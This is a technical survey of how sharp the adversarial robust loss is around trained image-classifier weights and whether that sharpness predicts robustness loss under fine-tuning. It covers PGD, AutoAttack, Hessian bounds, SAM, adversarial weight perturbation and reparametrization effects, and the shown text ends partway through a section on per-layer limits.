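# Sharpness of the Adversarial Loss Around Trained Weights and Safe Fine-Tuning

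## Robust loss, sharpness and what happens when weights move

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Adversarial training adjusts them so that the network keeps answering correctly when someone deliberately alters its inputs to cause a mistake. Fine-tuning trains a finished network further, usually on a smaller dataset and for a narrower purpose, and moves the weights again. Ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to protect the robustness gained earlier, so someone who fine-tunes a robust image classifier on their own photographs needs to know how much robustness is left. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) still describes preserving robustness as an open challenge.

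One way to estimate the damage in advance is to examine the loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs get worse, around the trained weights. The loss is sharp if it rises a lot when the weights move a set distance, and flat if it rises little. Modest fine-tuning should leave robustness mostly intact if the loss on adversarial inputs is flat around the trained weights, but a short run might destroy it if that loss is sharp.

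The clean loss is measured on unaltered inputs, and the robust loss on inputs altered, within a fixed limit, to make the loss as high as possible. Safety behaviour in language models, such as refusing harmful requests, is a separate property and not a loss. The difference between the two losses matters because a model can do well on unaltered inputs and fail completely on altered ones. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, 2019) reports an ordinary classifier that correctly labelled 95.01% of test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, but 0.00% of them under attack. An adversarially trained counterpart scored 87.25% on the unaltered images and 45.84% under attack.

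### Adversarial inputs and the robust loss

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines it as an altered image that the classifier assigns to a wrong class and that lies within a distance ε of the original. For images, the usual distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 of the full brightness range.

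Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a training objective. Write w for the weights, x for an input, y for its correct label, δ for the alteration and ℓ for the loss on one example. The robust loss is

R(w) = average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(w, x + δ, y) ]

and adversarial training looks for the w that makes R(w) small. This is a min-max problem: an inner search for the most damaging alteration, and an outer search for weights that do well even against it.

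Nobody can solve the inner search exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point inside the permitted region and repeats the step

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(w, x, y)) )

Each step moves every pixel a small amount α in whichever direction raises the loss. If this takes the image outside the limit, the projection Π brings it back. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that attacks that use only gradients would not do much better than PGD.

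PGD can still fail, which makes the model look more robust than it is. It can fail because the step size is badly chosen or because the gradient vanishes. If the model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, so PGD can't tell how to change the input. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Dividing all the model's class scores by a constant made PGD effective again without changing any of the model's decisions.

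AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the input that flips the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the model. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack nearly always found lower robust accuracy (the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack) than the original papers reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

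AutoAttack remains the standard test of adversarial robustness. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the 98 CIFAR-10 models that the RobustBench leaderboard lists at the 8/255 limit. Their mean robust accuracy is 53.44%, and the best reaches 75.28%, so even a very good robust model has limited robustness to lose. Measuring what remains after fine-tuning also requires a strong attack, because fine-tuning could make PGD less effective merely by making the model more confident, and the model would then appear to have kept its robustness.

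### What fine-tuning moves

The weight displacement d is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it. The fine-tuning method restricts both the length of d, written ‖d‖, and its direction.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Linear probing trains only the final classification layer, so d is zero everywhere else. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original matrices and adds the product of two much thinner matrices to some of them. This limits the change to a small family of directions, though the change may still be large within that family. BitFit is even narrower and trains only the bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output.

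Shafahi and colleagues tested how the choice of which layers to retrain affects robustness. They divided an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier into 17 blocks, reset the last few to fresh starting values and retrained those on ordinary images for 20,000 steps. Robustness did not drop when they retrained only the final blocks, and it rose slightly when they retrained just the last two. It fell suddenly as they retrained more blocks. A second classifier, trained on the 100-class CIFAR-100, behaved the same way.

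Layers that are reset and retrained are unlikely to end up close to their old weights, yet robustness survived as long as the earlier layers did not change. The length of d alone therefore cannot determine whether robustness survives.

The test used the same images for both stages, and the safest choice of layers may differ on a new task. *CARTL* (2021) moved adversarially trained models from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, and from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers. Retraining only the last layer could leave accuracy low, which also limits robustness because an image the model already misclassifies cannot count as robust. Retraining a few more layers raised both accuracy and robustness.

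Robustness can also rise and then fall during a run. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, tracked a vision transformer as they fine-tuned it on Caltech256, an object-recognition dataset. Robust accuracy, at the much smaller limit of 1/255, rose to about 25% by step 400 and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy reached roughly 90%. The starting model had no adversarial training, so the fall was not a loss of robustness gained through such training. Still, measuring robustness only at the end of a run can miss an earlier rise and fall.

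### A second-order estimate of the damage

To connect displacement with loss, approximate the robust loss near the trained weights by a quadratic function:

R(w + d) − R(w) ≈ g·d + ½ dᵀHd

Here g is the gradient of R with respect to the weights, so g·d is the slope along the displacement d times the length of d. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and ½ dᵀHd measures how the loss curves along d.

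The Hessian's eigenvectors are a set of mutually perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue λᵢ is the curvature in its direction. If cᵢ is the component of d along eigenvector i, then dᵀHd = Σ λᵢcᵢ², and the squares cᵢ² add up to ‖d‖². The sum is largest when the whole displacement lies along the direction with the largest eigenvalue λmax. At a minimum the gradient is zero, which leaves

R(w + d) − R(w) ≲ ½ λmax ‖d‖²

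In *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020) derived this bound for forgetting, which is the rise in a network's loss on one task after it trains on another. They varied dropout, learning rate, batch size and random starting point on two benchmarks of altered handwritten digits, and found that the bound correlated highly with the forgetting they measured. They used clean losses, and although the algebra also applies to the robust loss, its assumptions need more care there.

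The step has to be small enough for a quadratic to describe the loss. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that for larger displacements the approximation "can be arbitrarily bad". They rely on evidence that heavily overparametrized networks have well-behaved losses near their minima. If a behaviour stayed almost constant throughout a region of weight space (a basin) and failed outside it, no estimate made from derivatives at the centre would predict the failure.

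The adversarial inputs also have to be recomputed for the moved weights. R(w + d) is the loss under the worst alterations for those weights, which may differ from the worst alterations for the old weights. Reusing the old adversarial images can underestimate R(w + d) but cannot overestimate it, because the attacker could still choose the old alterations.

The same reasoning applies to curvature. The loss on a frozen set of worst-case images equals R at w and, where R is smooth, has the same gradient there (Danskin's theorem). Everywhere else it lies at or below R, so its curvature at w is no greater than R's. A Hessian computed on stored adversarial images therefore tends to make a model look flatter than it is.

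The robust loss sometimes has no Hessian, because its gradient can be discontinuous. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, show that the gradient of R can jump when a tiny change in the weights makes the attacker switch from one worst-case input to a quite different one. They bound the difference between the gradients at two weight settings by a term that shrinks as the settings get closer, plus a term proportional to ε that does not shrink.

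They illustrate the problem with a single weight θ, an input of 1 and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)). The attacker raises the input by ε when θ is positive and lowers it by ε when θ is negative, which puts a kink in the loss at θ = 0. With ε = 0.6, the slope there jumps from 0.2 to 0.8. With ε = 1.2, it jumps from −0.1 to 1.1, so the kink becomes the minimum. The loss has no second derivative at the kink, but moving the weight a set distance and recomputing the loss still gives a usable measure of sharpness.

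### Why the gradient is often not zero

The eigenvalue bound drops the term g·d, and for adversarially trained models there are several reasons to keep it.

Adversarial training may not reach a point where the gradient vanishes. Liu and colleagues tracked the gradient over the last 2,000 updates of CIFAR-10 models. It was almost zero by the end of ordinary training but stayed clearly above zero in adversarial training, where it was larger for larger ε. The adversarially trained weights were therefore still fluctuating when training stopped.

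Developers also stop early on purpose. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training reaches its lowest robust error on test data (the share of inputs misclassified under attack) partway through. On CIFAR-10, this error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. The robust loss on the training data kept falling throughout. This pattern is called robust overfitting, and the usual response is to keep the checkpoint with the lowest test error, even though further training would still reduce the training loss.

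*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also compared best and last checkpoints. It found that by the last checkpoint, the model had lost robustness on many test images but still classified the unaltered versions correctly, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the decline.

Weights at an exact minimum of the training loss need not be at a minimum of the test loss, which training does not minimize. During robust overfitting, an update that lowers the robust loss on training data raises it on test data. Fine-tuning can likewise raise or lower the robust loss at first. If g·d is negative, a short run of fine-tuning may even reduce it.

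### A sharp direction among 10,000 weights

Suppose a network with 10,000 weights is at a minimum, where the Hessian has one eigenvalue of 100 and the rest are zero. The loss therefore curves in one direction and is flat in the other 9,999. Suppose the weights then move a distance of 0.1.

A step of length 0.1 along the curved direction, where the curvature is 100, raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. A step of the same length in a random direction raises it by an average of 0.5/10,000 = 0.00005, because the squared component along any one eigenvector averages 1/10,000 of the squared length.

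Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in loss over all weight changes up to a set size. Near a smooth minimum, it depends on λmax, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Average-case sharpness, which is smaller, is the mean rise in loss over random weight changes of a set size. It depends on the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues) divided by the number of weights.

Fine-tuning moves the weights in a direction set by the new task's gradients, which is neither the worst-case direction nor a random one. Suppose this direction is only weakly aligned with the sharp eigenvector, with a cosine of 0.1. The loss then rises by 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005, which is a hundred times the random average and a hundredth of the worst case. Predicting the damage requires the curvature along the actual displacement, dᵀHd/‖d‖², which is unknown until someone has fine-tuned the model or at least computed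 the new task's gradients.

Mirzadeh and colleagues similarly note that if the displacement is effectively random relative to the eigenvectors, their bound becomes loose as the number of weights grows, and the trace should track forgetting better than λmax does. Whether fine-tuning directions are random in this sense is an empirical question, and the answer affects which of the two measures to use.

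Real networks show the contrast between random and worst-case directions. Liu and colleagues moved the weights of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models along random directions and saw no change in robust error on training or test data, but the error rose sharply along the top eigenvector. They also compared the adversarial alterations computed on opposite sides of the original weights. These stayed very similar for random directions but diverged along the top eigenvector, so stored adversarial images are least reliable where the loss is sharpest. The top eigenvalues also grew with ε. *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021) reports the same tendency for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and experimentally in a deeper network.

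If the gradient in the 10,000-weight example has length 1, the slope can raise the loss more than the sharpest curvature does at distances below 0.02. At a distance of 0.01, the slope term can add up to 0.01, compared with 0.005 from curvature. At a distance of 0.1, the slope term can add up to 0.1, compared with 0.5 from curvature.

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) defines both worst-case and average-case sharpness at any weights, not only at minima. The gradient contributes fully to worst-case sharpness but cancels out in average-case sharpness, because random steps go uphill as often as downhill.

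Published sharpness figures are easy to misread because papers measure step size differently. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) defines average-case sharpness using Gaussian noise added to each weight separately. Without per-weight scaling, noise of size 0.1 on each of 10,000 weights gives a total displacement of length about 10. The average rise in the example would then be ½ × 0.1² × 100 = 0.5, the same as the worst-case rise for a step of length 0.1.

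*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) computes the trace and the top eigenvalue both from derivatives and at a finite distance. It averages over random steps for the trace and searches for the steepest direction for the eigenvalue. It also adjusts for the scale of the weights, since rescaling a network's weights can change its measured sharpness without changing its outputs.

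### Sharpness-aware minimization

If sharpness predicts damage, a developer might train for flatness from the start. The best-known method is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced to improve accuracy on new data. Leaving aside a standard penalty on large weights, its objective is

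min over w of [ max over ‖e‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + e) ]

where L is the training loss and e a change to the weights of length at most ρ. The form resembles adversarial training, with the perturbation applied to the weights instead of the inputs.

As with inputs, the inner maximum is too expensive to find exactly. SAM replaces L(w + e) by its first-order approximation L(w) + e·∇L(w), which is largest when e points along the gradient:

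ê = ρ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

The algorithm computes ê, evaluates the gradient at w + ê, and applies that gradient to the original weights w. Each update needs two backward passes instead of one. The gradient calculation leaves out the terms that arise because ê depends on w. When Foret and colleagues included those terms, performance unexpectedly got worse.

SAM reduced test error on CIFAR-100 from 18.8% to 16.5% for one widely used network, even though the comparison runs could train for twice as many epochs. Both errors were measured on unperturbed images, and L was the clean loss. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) applies a similar idea to the robust loss.

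The kind of sharpness SAM reduces depends on how many examples each step uses. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (2022) proves that SAM minimizes worst-direction sharpness when each step uses the full dataset, and average-direction sharpness when each step uses a single example. In the 10,000-weight network, these two kinds of sharpness differed by a factor of 10,000.

Better results after SAM may have causes other than flatness. Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why Is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, studied CIFAR-10 with 30% of the training labels corrupted, where SAM's best test accuracy was 17% higher than that of ordinary training. SAM's accuracy peaked midway through training, long before the loss converged, so the sharpness of a final minimum could hardly explain the gain. They then applied SAM's perturbation only to the network's Jacobian, the derivative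 of its outputs with respect to its weights, and kept nearly all of the benefit. In a two-layer linear network, this roughly amounts to penalizing large activations and large last-layer weights. Adding such penalties to ordinary training of deep networks recovered a substantial part of the gain. An experiment on whether flatness protects a model during fine-tuning therefore has to measure sharpness itself, and not just compare models trained with and without SAM.

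## Adversarial weight perturbation, a way to train for a flat robust loss

After 200 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a PreAct ResNet-18 (a common 18-layer image classifier) had a robust accuracy of 84% on its training images but only 43% on test images. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) contrasts this 41-point gap with ordinary training on unaltered images, where the gap stays below 10 points. Wu, Xia and Wang linked the larger gap to the sharpness of the robust loss around the trained weights, and developed adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) to flatten that loss.

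AWP was designed to improve robustness on new images. It also gave other researchers a way to produce the flat models they needed to test a separate question, whether a flatter robust loss also protects a model during later fine-tuning.

### Robust overfitting

Much of the gap comes from robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues found on all four datasets they tried. On CIFAR-100, robust test error rose from a low of 71.9% to 78.6% by the end of training. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, it rose from 39.0% to 45.6%. The largest rise was on ImageNet, from 63.0% to 94.8%, where the attacks were limited by the overall (Euclidean) length of the alteration instead of the largest pixel change.

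The obvious remedies for overfitting did little. Smoother learning-rate schedules still led to it, and their best checkpoints were worse. Changing the network's size did not prevent it either. Penalties on large weights and common forms of data augmentation did no better than early stopping. Training with extra unlabelled images was the only remedy that sometimes beat early stopping, but its results varied widely from epoch to epoch.

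Early stopping also explained much of the field's apparent progress. TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training that balances clean and robust error, had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. Standard adversarial training did about as well when Rice and colleagues stopped it early. A fair test of AWP therefore compares it with an early-stopped model as well as the overfitted one from the end of training.

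Robust overfitting remains a problem. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) notes that it is milder at an attack limit of 2/255 than at larger ones. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* calls it a central failure mode and points to sharp loss landscapes and memorization of non-robust examples as key factors.

### Plotting the robust loss around the weights

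Wu, Xia and Wang examined how sharp the robust loss was by moving the weights along a random direction u and plotting R(w + αu) against the distance α. They drew u from a Gaussian distribution and rescaled it filter by filter. A filter is a small block of weights that a convolutional layer slides across the image. They gave each block of u the same length as the matching filter, which keeps the scale of the weights from distorting comparisons between networks.

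Wu, Xia and Wang ran PGD again from the start against the moved weights at every value of α. They think two earlier groups failed to find the expected link between sharpness and the robustness gap because those groups had reused adversarial images made for the original weights. The new curves had similar shapes along ten different random directions.

The new attack also has to be strong enough. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) studied catastrophic overfitting, which differs from robust overfitting. It occurs when a network trained against a one-step attack suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks. Within 100 batches, a ResNet-18's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout.

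Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones and recomputed the attacks along the way. The loss under the one-step attack stayed within 7.5% of its starting level, so the path would have looked flat to anyone measuring sharpness with that attack, but 69–77% of the robustness to PGD disappeared.

With PGD, Wu, Xia and Wang found that the robust loss stayed flat until about epoch 103, when test robustness peaked, and then became sharper as the gap between training and test robustness widened. Under a cyclic learning-rate schedule, the gap did not widen much until about epoch 175, and the loss also sharpened later. They saw the same pattern with other architectures, datasets and attack types. This is a correlation, and both changes could come from the network fitting its training images more closely.

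They also compared training methods and found that the flatter a method's robust loss was, the smaller its gap. The early-stopped model was the flattest and had the smallest gap. But it was not the most robust on test images, because its robust accuracy on training images was only 60%, about 20 points lower than at the end of the full run.

Test robustness equals training robustness minus the gap between them, and flatness affects only the gap. A network that ignored its input would have almost no gap but no useful robustness. Wu, Xia and Wang therefore conclude that flatness improves test robustness only if training robustness is already high.

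### How AWP works

AWP minimizes the robust loss at the worst nearby weights:

min over w of [ max over v of R(w + v) ], with ‖vₗ‖ ≤ γ‖wₗ‖ for every layer l

Here v is the change to the weights, and γ limits its size relative to each layer. R(w + v) equals R(w) plus the increase R(w + v) − R(w), so minimizing the objective favors a robust loss that is both low and flat. Each training step in the method's default form works as follows.

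1. Run ten steps of PGD against the current weights w to produce a batch of adversarial images.
2. Compute the gradient of the average loss on these images with respect to the weights. Move each layer uphill along its part of the gradient, gₗ, as far as the limit allows: vₗ = γ‖wₗ‖ gₗ / ‖gₗ‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at the perturbed weights w + v, with the same adversarial images.
4. Return to w and take an ordinary descent step there, using the gradient from w + v.

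Each image gets its own alteration, but the whole batch shares one weight perturbation v, so v has to raise the average loss over the batch.

By default, the method does not regenerate the adversarial images after perturbing the weights, so it only approximates the worst case. Wu, Xia and Wang tried alternating between perturbing the images and the weights several times, but this added little robustness. Taking five or ten steps on the weights instead of one made almost no difference.

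AWP adds about 8% to training time. Ten PGD steps and a weight update already need eleven backward passes, and AWP adds one more.

The relative limit serves two purposes. First, it accounts for layers having weights of very different sizes, since a fixed limit could be negligible in one layer and destructive in another. Second, it accounts for rescaling in networks with ReLU units, which pass positive values through unchanged and set negative ones to zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves such a network's outputs unchanged, but under a fixed limit it would change how much damage a perturbation could do. AWP's limits scale with the weights. At γ = 0.005, a layer whose weights have length 20 may move by 0.1, and if those weights are multiplied by 10, it may move by 1.

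### The PAC-Bayes argument

Wu, Xia and Wang justify AWP with a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of theorem that limits the test error of a network whose weights have random noise added. Let R count robust errors, and let u be Gaussian noise on the weights. With high probability,

average test R(w + u) ≤ training R(w) + [ average training R(w + u) − training R(w) ] + complexity term

The complexity term depends on the number of training images and on how far the noisy weights are from a distribution chosen in advance. The paper treats this term as a constant if the noise is proportional to the length of the weight vector. The gap then depends on the bracketed term, which is the average-case sharpness.

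AWP instead reduces worst-case sharpness. Wu, Xia and Wang connect this to average sharpness by observing that an average cannot exceed a maximum. This holds only if the average and the maximum are taken over the same weight changes. Gaussian noise has no fixed limit, but AWP searches only a small region around the weights. The bound also applies to the network with noise added, not the one a developer would deploy. It gives a reason to expect flatness to help, but no guarantee for a particular model trained with AWP.

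### What AWP gained and what it cost

Wu, Xia and Wang trained PreAct ResNet-18 models with and without AWP and tested them with 20-step PGD at the 8/255 limit. All figures are percentages of test images.

| Dataset | Training | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last checkpoint | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Standard adversarial | 53.36 | 44.49 | 92.18 |
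| SVHN | With AWP | 59.12 | 55.87 | 93.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard adversarial | 52.79 | 44.44 | 85.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | With AWP | 55.39 | 54.73 | 82.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard adversarial | 27.22 | 20.82 | 56.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | With AWP | 30.71 | 30.28 | 54.19 |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy dropped by 8.35 points between the best and last checkpoints without AWP and by 0.66 points with it, so AWP removed most of the robust overfitting. Its gain in robust accuracy over an early-stopped model was smaller, at 2.6 points, and clean accuracy fell by 3.57 points. Against attacks limited by Euclidean distance, AWP improved robustness on all three datasets without lowering clean accuracy.

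The gains held under AutoAttack on a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, although some were modest. On CIFAR-10, AWP raised robust accuracy from 52.60% to 54.04% for standard adversarial training and from 53.08% to 56.17% for TRADES. It added only half a percentage point to RST, which also trains on unlabelled images and already reached 59.53% on a similar network.

In one of these comparisons, Wu, Xia and Wang adversarially fine-tuned a pre-trained model for 50 epochs, and adding AWP raised its AutoAttack accuracy from 54.92% to 57.39%. They applied AWP during the fine-tuning, which still used adversarial images, so the result gives no direct evidence that a model flattened beforehand would keep its robustness through ordinary fine-tuning.

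Perturbation sizes (γ) between 0.001 and 0.005 worked well for both standard adversarial training and TRADES. As with the early-stopped model, the flattest model was not the most robust. At γ = 0.02, the robust loss was flattest and the gap smallest, but robustness fell on both training and test images.

Random weight perturbations had to be about as large as the weights (γ = 1) to raise the robust loss noticeably, whereas AWP raised it much more at γ = 0.005. Training with random perturbations barely improved robustness up to γ = 0.3 and reduced it from about γ = 0.6. At γ = 1, the resulting model was roughly as flat along random directions as an AWP model, but much less robust.

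AWP also prepares the network only for small weight changes. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026), which studies the clean loss, found that training against worst-case weight changes gave the best tolerance of small random noise but performed poorly against large noise. Fine-tuning can also move weights further than the fraction of a percent that AWP usually allows, although its changes are not random noise.

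### How adversarial training changes sharpness

AWP counteracts a sharpening that adversarial training may itself cause. In *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, Yamada, Kanai and colleagues analyse a linear classifier with labels y = ±1. If the attacker may move each input by a Euclidean distance ε, the worst move is straight towards the wrong side of the decision boundary, and the loss on one example becomes

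log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖))

At weights where the gradient is zero for every training example separately, the Hessian has eigenvalue ε/(2‖w‖) in every direction perpendicular to w, and zero along w. For weights of equal length, training with a larger ε therefore produces a sharper robust loss.

The assumption is very strong because, at finite weights, the gradient for an example is zero only if yx = εw/‖w‖. All the examples in a class would therefore have to be the same point, exactly ε from the boundary. Real datasets are not like this, so the experiments are better evidence. In a linear classifier that separated handwritten zeros from ones, the three largest eigenvalues grew almost linearly with ε.

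Yamada and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and the loss plotted along random directions again became sharper as ε grew. On CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test accuracy rose from 5.11 points for a model trained and tested without attacks to 12.83 at ε = 8/255 and 21.95 at ε = 16/255.

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, instead followed sharpness through a training run. They started from a pattern already known in ordinary training. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that when each step uses the whole dataset, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian typically rises to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and then hovers there. On a quadratic with curvature λ, gradient descent diverges if λ exceeds 2/η, because each step multiplies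 the distance from the minimum by |1 − ηλ|.

Feng and Paudice found a different second stage under adversarial training. Sharpness rose, then oscillated while declining over the long run, and ended well below 2/η. They saw this in four kinds of network, including a ResNet and a vision transformer. When they replaced the attacks with small random changes to the loss at each step, sharpness behaved as in ordinary training, so a changing loss alone did not explain the decline.

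A model with two weights, a and b, shows how an attacker can have this effect. The model predicts (a + z)b for an input z, and the correct output for z = 0 is 0. Without an attacker, any weights with ab = 0 are optimal, and gradient descent settles at a point where b is large and the sharpness is close to 2/η. If an attacker can change z by up to c, the largest possible output in magnitude is (|a| + c)|b|, which is zero only if b = 0. Gradient descent then has to shrink b, and the final sharpness is of order η + c², far below 2/η when η and c are small.

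The studies measure different things:

| Study | Loss | Sharpness measure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Xia and Wang | Robust cross-entropy, with new attacks at each point | Rise along random directions | Checkpoints from one run, and different training methods |
| Yamada and colleagues | Each model's own robust cross-entropy, including the attacker's response | Hessian eigenvalues for linear models, random directions for ResNet-18 | Finished models trained with different ε |
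| Feng and Paudice | Squared error on frozen adversarial images | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Successive steps of one run, and adversarial with ordinary training |

The main findings of Yamada and colleagues and of Feng and Paudice are compatible, because a larger ε can leave the finished model sharper even if sharpness declines late in each run. Their comparisons with ordinary training are in tension, since ordinary training produced the flatter model in one study and the sharper model in the other.

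The choice of loss probably explains part of this. The curvature of cross-entropy shrinks as a network becomes confident and correct on its training data, so an ordinary classifier can end up very flat. The curvature of squared error doesn't shrink this way, and in Feng and Paudice's experiments the sharpness under ordinary training stayed near 2/η.

Freezing the adversarial images can matter just as much. In the theorem of Yamada and colleagues, all the curvature comes from how the attack changes with the weights. At the minimum they assume, the attack moves every input to the origin, where the classifier outputs zero whatever its weights are. If those inputs were frozen, the loss would be completely flat. Feng and Paudice freeze the inputs in their network experiments because differentiating through the attack would take too much computation. For a similar reason, *On the Escaping Efficiency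 of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025) uses plots along rescaled directions instead of the Hessian.

A drop in the learning rate may also explain the late sharpening in Wu, Xia and Wang's runs. Their learning rate fell tenfold at epoch 100, which raises the 2/η threshold tenfold and lets training remain in sharper regions. Under their other two schedules, sharpening also came after the learning rate had dropped well below its peak. Feng and Paudice, by contrast, kept the learning rate constant. This explanation remains a conjecture because the threshold is not exact for the small batches that Wu, Xia and Wang used.

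Feng and Paudice's setting was also far from normal practice. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes, processed all of them at every step, and kept the attack limit between 2/255 and 4/255. Their results do not show that a standard robust classifier becomes flatter if training continues.

### AWP in current robust training

AWP is still a common baseline, and its gains are close to those first reported. *ExGrad* (2026) trained a WideResNet-28-4 on CIFAR-10 and measured AutoAttack accuracy of 49.12% with standard adversarial training and 51.07% with AWP. Clean accuracy was nearly the same, at 83.00% and 82.62%. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists AWP at 50.09% on CIFAR-10 and 25.16% on CIFAR-100 with a smaller network, and reports a newer method that balances clean and robust accuracy better.

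Researchers also use AWP outside standard image classification. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) uses it as a baseline for classifiers that can decline to answer. *SAFE* (2026) applies it to brain-computer interfaces, where each participant's device trains a shared model without sharing raw data. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) covers it in work on fine-tuning models that connect images with text.

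AWP contributes less when developers combine it with other methods, as they often do. Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, added methods one at a time to the training of a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 48.81% to 49.93% after adding a running average of the weights, to 50.72% after adding AWP, and to 51.18% after adding softened labels, which give some probability to classes other than the correct one.

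Training with softened labels alone reached 50.38% and also flattened the robust loss along random directions, even though it never perturbed the weights. A flat robust loss can therefore be a by-product of changes that improve robustness in other ways, so it is harder to credit AWP's gains to flatness alone.

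## Measuring flatness across adversarially trained models

Wu, Xia and Wang judged flatness by comparing curves on a plot. That works for a few models but gives no number for ranking many. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is such a number, but rescaling the weights can change it without changing the function the network computes.

### The same function with a different curvature

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, worked out how rescaling affects curvature. For example, AWP's relative limits account for a rescaling that multiplies one layer of a ReLU network by 10 and divides the next by 10. After this rescaling, a small step in the first layer changes the output a tenth as much as before, and a step in the second changes it ten times as much. Curvature is a second derivative, so it falls by a factor of 100 in the first layer and rises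 by a factor of 100 in the second.

Consider a two-layer linear network with one weight per layer, trained to output 1 for an input of 1 with the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give zero loss, but the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 2 at the first and 100.01 at the second.

Dinh and colleagues proved that for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent minimum whose Hessian has an arbitrarily large top eigenvalue. In deeper networks, rescaling can enlarge many eigenvalues at once, so examining the whole spectrum does not solve the problem.

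Rescaling the layers can also change sharpness measured by the loss at a finite distance. The first layer can be shrunk until its norm equals the allowed step, and the second enlarged so that the network's outputs stay the same. A single step can then set the first layer to zero, making the network give the same output for every input. A third definition of flatness, the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss stays low, is infinite for every minimum of a network that can be rescaled this way.

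Despite these results, Dinh and colleagues accept the evidence that, among minima found by standard training, the flatter ones tend to do better on new data. They object to comparing sharpness figures without specifying how the weights are parametrized.

Rescaled copies also respond differently to fine-tuning. In the two-weight network, increasing w₂ by 0.01 raises the loss by 0.00005 from (1, 1) but by 0.005 from (10, 0.1). For the same output error, the gradient for w₂ is also ten times larger at the second setting, so gradient descent would take a bigger step there. Raw curvature is therefore a poor way to compare the functions two networks compute, but it can still help predict fine-tuning damage if one knows how far each layer will move.

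### A limit relative to each layer

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, demonstrated the problem on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. In this network, batch normalization follows each convolutional layer and standardizes its outputs, which cancels any rescaling of the layer's weights. Doubling the weights of all these layers lowered the top eigenvalue from 1990 to 505, and halving them raised it to 7936, while robust error stayed at 62.8%. Stutz and colleagues computed these eigenvalues from the clean loss, so they show the effect of rescaling but not the curvature of the robust loss.

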